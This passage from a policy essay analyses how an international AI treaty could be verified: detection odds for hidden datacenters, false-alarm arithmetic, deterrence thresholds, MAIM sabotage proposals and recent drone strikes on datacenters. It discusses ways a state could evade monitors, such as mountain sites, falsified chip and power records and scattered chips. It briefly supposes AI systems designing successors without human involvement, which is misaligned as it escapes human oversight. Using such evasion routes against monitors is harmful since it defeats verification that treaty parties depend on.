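A government might fear that inspectors would steal its AI secrets or look for military ones. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposed agreement.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected country cover sensitive equipment, put away documents and limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms. These protections should work fairly well in a search for undeclared chips, because inspectors only need to know whether the chips are there. Checking what declared chips are computing is more intrusive and requires the technical safeguards described earlier.

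The locations of datacenters are harder to protect. A rival could use a complete list to choose targets, so a government that fears sabotage might refuse to provide one even if it trusted the inspectors. India and Pakistan have dealt with a similar problem by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. They have kept this up through several military crises, although neither can be sure the other's list is complete.

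### What about countries outside the treaty?

A treaty is of limited use if another country can continue training large AI models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China alone might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

They expect most countries to join if these two lead. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making machines to non-members, and would stop them from renting chips in member countries. This should work well against a country that can't make its own chips, because it could not replace its suppliers quickly.

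Restricting access to chips is a poor answer if China stays out of the treaty. The United States already uses similar restrictions against China. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department moved in November 2026 to further limit China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas datacenters where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent also said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is still allowed to buy, as it tries to build its own supply. The more chips China can make itself, the less it would lose by refusing to join, and the more a treaty would depend on inspectors inside Chinese factories.

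### Does the technology exist?

*The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a small group of engineers still developing the technology that could make a slowdown possible. Baker and colleagues likewise say that many of the devices they recommend don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

This objection is strong against a treaty that allows some uses of a datacenter and forbids others, but weaker against the search for hidden sites, which relies mainly on satellites, sales records, informants and inspectors. A complete shutdown would also need less new technology, since monitors would only have to confirm that the chips were off.

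Some preparation could begin without a treaty. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute among AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland argues that almost any limit on AI research would need these audited reports, because a company could otherwise get around the limit with unmonitored compute. The reports would give treaty monitors a better starting list of known chips, but they would not reveal a secret government project.

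### Would either government accept the terms?

The strongest objection at the moment is that the United States and China may not agree to inspections. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed regulation that would control or stifle AI and would not let it happen, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, but that does not commit him to admitting foreign inspectors.

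Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They want a draft ready in case leaders change their minds quickly. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September while saying he was reluctant to add new guardrails, which is some evidence that positions can change. However, an alert system requires each side to give up very little, and inspections of secret sites would require them to give up far more.

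Another approach is to start with national rules. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This approach would not need China's consent at first, but it would not give the United States any new way to find a hidden Chinese project.

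Delaying chip tracking until the politics improve would make hidden compute harder to find, because monitors would also have to trace every AI chip sold in the meantime.

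## Is imperfect detection good enough?

Inspectors could not prove that a country had no hidden datacenter, even if a treaty let them into every building they asked to see. Governments therefore have to decide how much doubt they can accept, which depends on what they plan to do with the evidence. A 2% chance that a warehouse contains a secret cluster would justify ordering a sharper satellite image, but not bombing the warehouse.

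### How much do several weak methods add up to?

As an illustration, suppose monitors look for one hidden site using satellites, chip records, electricity data, whistleblowers and spies, and each method has a 30% chance of finding it. If the methods work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

**1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%**

In practice the methods are not independent, because one precaution can defeat several of them. A site inside a mountain is hard to see with either ordinary or thermal satellites. A government that controls both the chip factory and the power company can falsify both sets of records. Monitors also use one method to guide another. Analysts may study satellite images of a valley only because a spy named it, so without the spy they would miss the site in the images too.

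Suppose half of all hidden sites are careless and half are careful, and each method has a 50% chance of finding a careless site but a 10% chance of finding a careful one. The average chance per method is still 30%, but the five methods together would find 97% of the careless sites and 41% of the careful ones, or 69% overall. A state that knows how monitors work will try to build careful sites, so 41% is the more relevant figure.

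A search that finds nothing is still useful. If a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a hidden site, and a search with an 83% chance of finding it turns up nothing, the government should lower its estimate to 4%. If the search had only a 41% chance of finding the site, the government should lower its estimate to 13%.

### How many alarms would be false?

A second illustration concerns false alarms. Suppose a country has 1,000 suspect sites, of which one is real, and monitors have a test that catches 90% of real sites and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones:

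**999 × 5% ≈ 50 false alarms**

The test would probably flag the real site too, but fewer than 2% of the flagged sites would be real. Monitors can improve on this by applying further tests to the sites they have already flagged. If each new test is equally accurate and independent of the others, the results are:

| Tests a site must fail | Innocent sites still flagged | Chance of still flagging the real site | Share of flagged sites that are real |
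| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 50 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Two | 2.5 | 81% | 24% |
| Three | 0.1 | 73% | 85% |

The extra tests remove nearly all the false alarms but raise the chance of missing the real site from 10% to 27%. The United States and Russia allowed each other 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting every site flagged by one test would take almost three years, while visiting only those flagged by two tests would take about two months.

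Monitors could instead investigate any site that fails even one of five tests. They would be less likely to miss the real site, but if each test wrongly flags 5% of innocent sites, they would get about 226 false alarms.

### How sure does a government need to be?

A government should act on a suspicion if ignoring it would do more harm on average than acting on it wrongly. This gives a minimum probability:

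**minimum probability = harm of a wrong action ÷ (harm of a wrong action + harm of a missed violation)**

The table uses invented ratios to show how widely the minimum can vary.

| Action | Assumed harm | Minimum probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order a sharper satellite image | A missed violation is 999 times as bad as a wasted image | 0.1% |
| Demand an inspection | A missed violation is 19 times as bad as a wrong accusation | 5% |
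| Impose sanctions | A missed violation is 3 times as bad as wrong sanctions | 25% |
| Attack the site | A wrong attack is 9 times as bad as a missed violation | 90% |

With these ratios, failing one test would justify only taking a sharper image of the site, and failing two would justify an inspection. Even failing three would not justify an attack.

### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so some tremors would need on-site inspection. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) stresses that no technical expert had produced either number; each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

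A rough calculation shows how much the disputed number of inspections mattered. Suppose seismologists could not explain 50 tremors a year, and inspectors visited the sites of some of them, chosen at random. If one tremor was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6% chance of finding it and seven would have a 14% chance. If five were tests, three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one and seven would have a 55% chance. Seven inspections would have been much better than three against a series of tests, but neither number would have made detection nearly certain.

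Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, draws three warnings from the history of arms control. One is that giving monitors the access they need also exposes secrets. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognize, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons. An AI cluster falls somewhere in between, because it is easy to see but the same chips may serve commercial customers and the military. An inspector who checks the size of a training run could therefore also learn how quickly a country can mobilize its computing power.

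Better monitoring can also improve spying. The AI systems that look for forbidden training can work out a company's development schedule from harmless-looking records. A government has to consider what a rival could learn from the same records years later, with better AI. More capable monitoring may therefore make the government less willing to share anything.

Daley also warns that what counts as "adequate" verification is decided politically. During the test-ban debates, scientists pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but how practical it was depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a ban could assume that everything would go well for the cheater, while supporters could emphasize the difficulties.

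These problems make each other worse. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty can then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increases the fear of spying.

The warning about politics applies most directly to hidden compute, because a critic can always describe another hiding place. An underwater datacenter is a good modern equivalent of the cavity, since it is possible but expensive and awkward. Daley recommends that both sides agree in advance which kinds of cheating to test for, have independent teams repeat the tests, and publish how uncertain the results are. An international group of scientists did similar work for two decades before countries agreed on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles.

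### What does it mean to detect a violation in time?

Arms control treaties don't usually require monitors to catch every violation. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze told the Senate that verification is effective if it reveals any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies a similar idea to nuclear material. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon in weeks.

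AI has no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg threshold. A compute threshold is the nearest substitute, but it becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Detection also has a stricter deadline for AI, because once training finishes, a cheater can copy the model onto storage drives and hide it. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden training run after that "provides information, not a warning".

The chance that monitors detect a project in time depends heavily on how long the project lasts. The table assumes that the chance of discovery is the same each month and independent of other months.

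| Chance of discovery each month | Secret use of a declared cluster for one month | Two years to build and use a hidden site | An 11-year hidden project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 21% | 73% |
| 5% | 5% | 71% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% | Over 99% |

If the AI Futures Project is right that a secret project might need more than ten years, even poor monitoring would probably expose it. However, assuming that the chance of detection stays constant over time overstates the odds of exposure. A site is easiest to notice during construction, and one that has stayed hidden for five years is probably better concealed than most.

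The other side also needs time to respond. If governments take 15 days to get inspectors into a building, they have to detect a one-month run in its first half to have any chance of stopping it. If they respond by restarting their own AI programs, they may need many months. Daley therefore wants checks that run continuously during training, a fast procedure for resolving suspicions, and penalties the parties have agreed on in advance.

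### When does a modest chance of getting caught deter cheating?

A government that weighs only the average outcome will cheat unless the chance of getting caught is greater than:

**prize ÷ (prize + penalty)**

A 20% chance of detection is enough to deter a state if the penalty is four times as large as the prize, but monitors need a 90% chance if the prize is nine times as large as the penalty. A modest chance of detection is therefore enough to deter a state from seeking a small advantage, such as a slightly better commercial model, if it would lose access to chips and foreign markets when caught.

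Imperfect detection is probably not enough if leaders believe that superintelligence would give them lasting dominance, because no sanction would outweigh what they hoped to gain. Daley similarly argues that two states may join a treaty and accept monitoring if neither expects a lead to last, but that a leading state that expects a permanent advantage has little reason to agree.

A hidden project is easier to deter if it is unlikely to succeed. If the prize is nine times the penalty, deterring a project that is certain to succeed takes a 90% chance of detection, but deterring one with a one in ten chance of success takes only about 47%. A treaty that makes hidden projects small and slow, and so less likely to succeed, therefore helps deter them even if it doesn't help monitors find them.

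Fear of a rival can also outweigh the threat of a penalty. A government that expects its rival to cheat may see honesty as riskier than cheating, especially if it thinks the loser of an AI race would lose everything.

### Could states deter each other without a treaty?

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under this proposal, if one state made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the methods range from covert operations that spoil training runs to physical damage.

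The name MAIM comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM also doesn't require the victim to know who was responsible. They suggest that a rival should act if huge numbers of AI systems begin designing their successors without human involvement. Before anyone attacks, governments would discuss what they consider unacceptable and escalate in steps.

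Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposed limits are unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* notes that China could very likely steal an American model, which might let it keep up even if its own industry fell behind. If so, China would have less reason to attack.

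Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, make a more basic objection. A state that gives up its AI project because of the threat loses much the same thing as it would in an attack, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. In the deterrence formula, the penalty is only the wasted project, while the prize may be enormous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend money and time protecting itself, which would slow its research.

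### Would rivals know when to attack?

Sabotage can deter only if each state can see how close the other is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) identifies four obstacles. First, chips and datacenters are poor measures of progress because a better algorithm can matter more. For example, officials in Washington said the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them in January 2025. Second, a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it. Third, many companies are developing advanced AI at many sites, and intelligence agencies would have to watch them all. Fourth, spying on a rival's progress can itself provoke a crisis, partly because the same spies can also steal the technology.

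Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly doubts that great powers would recognize the critical point before superintelligence arrived.

Errors in either direction could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, the United States attacks after seeing China stockpile advanced chips, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. The opposite mistake would be to overlook a new design and let China reach superintelligence first. Each side also has a reason to spread false information that makes its AI look less advanced.

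High stakes make a mistaken attack more likely. If a government believes that missing a superintelligence project would be 19 times as bad as a wrong attack, it should attack once it sees a 5% chance that a rival has such a project. Attacks at that threshold would be mistaken 19 times out of 20. A rival that understood this reasoning might strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs raise the odds of conflict, but argue that any race to superintelligence has these problems. They expect talks, gradual escalation and verification to make the situation more stable. They also say that in most forecasts, fully automated AI research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to react.

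Their reply is fair as a comparison with an unmanaged race. But it doesn't solve Arnold's problem, because a state still needs reliable evidence to decide how far to escalate. The months or years that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would help only if other governments knew when they had begun.

### Are governments preparing to attack datacenters?

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, imagines that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, already exists or soon will. Its author, former Obama administration official Jacob Stokes, recommends a planning exercise on how Washington could intervene against a Chinese AGI project, and at what point. He also wants the government to prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. Headlines in September said that Stokes wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese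 datacenters.

*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the more alarming parts of Stokes's argument. Stokes writes that a country that had fallen behind could try physical infiltration or cyberattacks, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions."

However, recommending an exercise is not the same as recommending an attack. Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. This weakens the case for a risky early strike. Like Arnold, he recognizes that AGI may not arrive as a distinct or observable event.

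Attacks on datacenters have already happened for other reasons. In October 2026 a Ukrainian drone attack shut down a datacenter owned by the Russian internet company Yandex. It was the third strike on Yandex's facilities in four days, according to ABC News' *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026). President Zelensky said Ukraine was responding to Russian attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure, including datacenters (Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox.'* (2026)).

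*Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that the strikes caused major disruption to daily life. Viral posts also claimed that Russian influence operations had suddenly declined, but experts saw no evidence of this, according to *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops* (Fornusek, 2026).

The damage to Russian AI may last longer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that the datacenters held three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will struggle to replace. It predicts little effect on the global AI race because Russia is far behind the United States and China.

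In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it could not restore access to data held only at two of these datacenters, although most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups.

These attacks show that a country can disable a large datacenter with drones if it knows where the building is. They are weak evidence about MAIM, because neither Ukraine nor Iran was trying to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. The Ukrainian case does show that the threat of retaliation can fail to protect datacenters, at least between countries already at war.

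### Would the threat of attack drive compute underground?

If a datacenter is harder to find than to destroy, its owner can protect it by keeping its location secret. Iraq's nuclear program is a worrying precedent. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq built up a secret enrichment program over the next decade, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War. Historians disagree about what Iraq would have done without the attack, but the bombing gave it a strong reason to hide the work.

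Hendrycks and Khoja think burying AI projects would be difficult and costly because the largest datacenters are too big and hot to put underground easily. They expect that any state that tried it would lose ground in the AI race. They also argue that heavily protecting a project would reveal a state's hostile intentions, which could justify stronger action. Their argument is convincing for gigawatt sites but weaker for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, because the datacenter in Norway's Lefdal mine already has almost enough power to run one.

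A government that feared attack could also afford to scatter its chips, since training across 20 sites takes only about 1.8 times as much compute as training at one. An attacker would then have to find and hit many buildings instead of one.

So far, few owners seem to be hiding datacenters because of the attacks. The UAE is reportedly reviewing its plans for the enormous Stargate campus, which Iran has threatened, but this is not evidence that it will bury or conceal the chips. Most datacenters serve customers and belong to companies that have to tell investors and local authorities about them, though a military project would have more freedom to hide its datacenters.

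A government could declare a buried site and let inspectors in while relying on the rock for protection. Even so, satellites would reveal less about the site, and monitors would depend more on the government's cooperation. Lawful underground sites would also make illegal ones harder to recognize. If fear of attack raised the number of suspect sites from 1,000 to 3,000, with still only one of them illegal, the test with a 5% error rate would produce about 150 false alarms instead of 50.

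A treaty could reduce the incentive to hide datacenters by banning attacks on declared ones, as India and Pakistan do for each other's nuclear facilities. But a government that expected its rival to break the ban would still want some undeclared chips.
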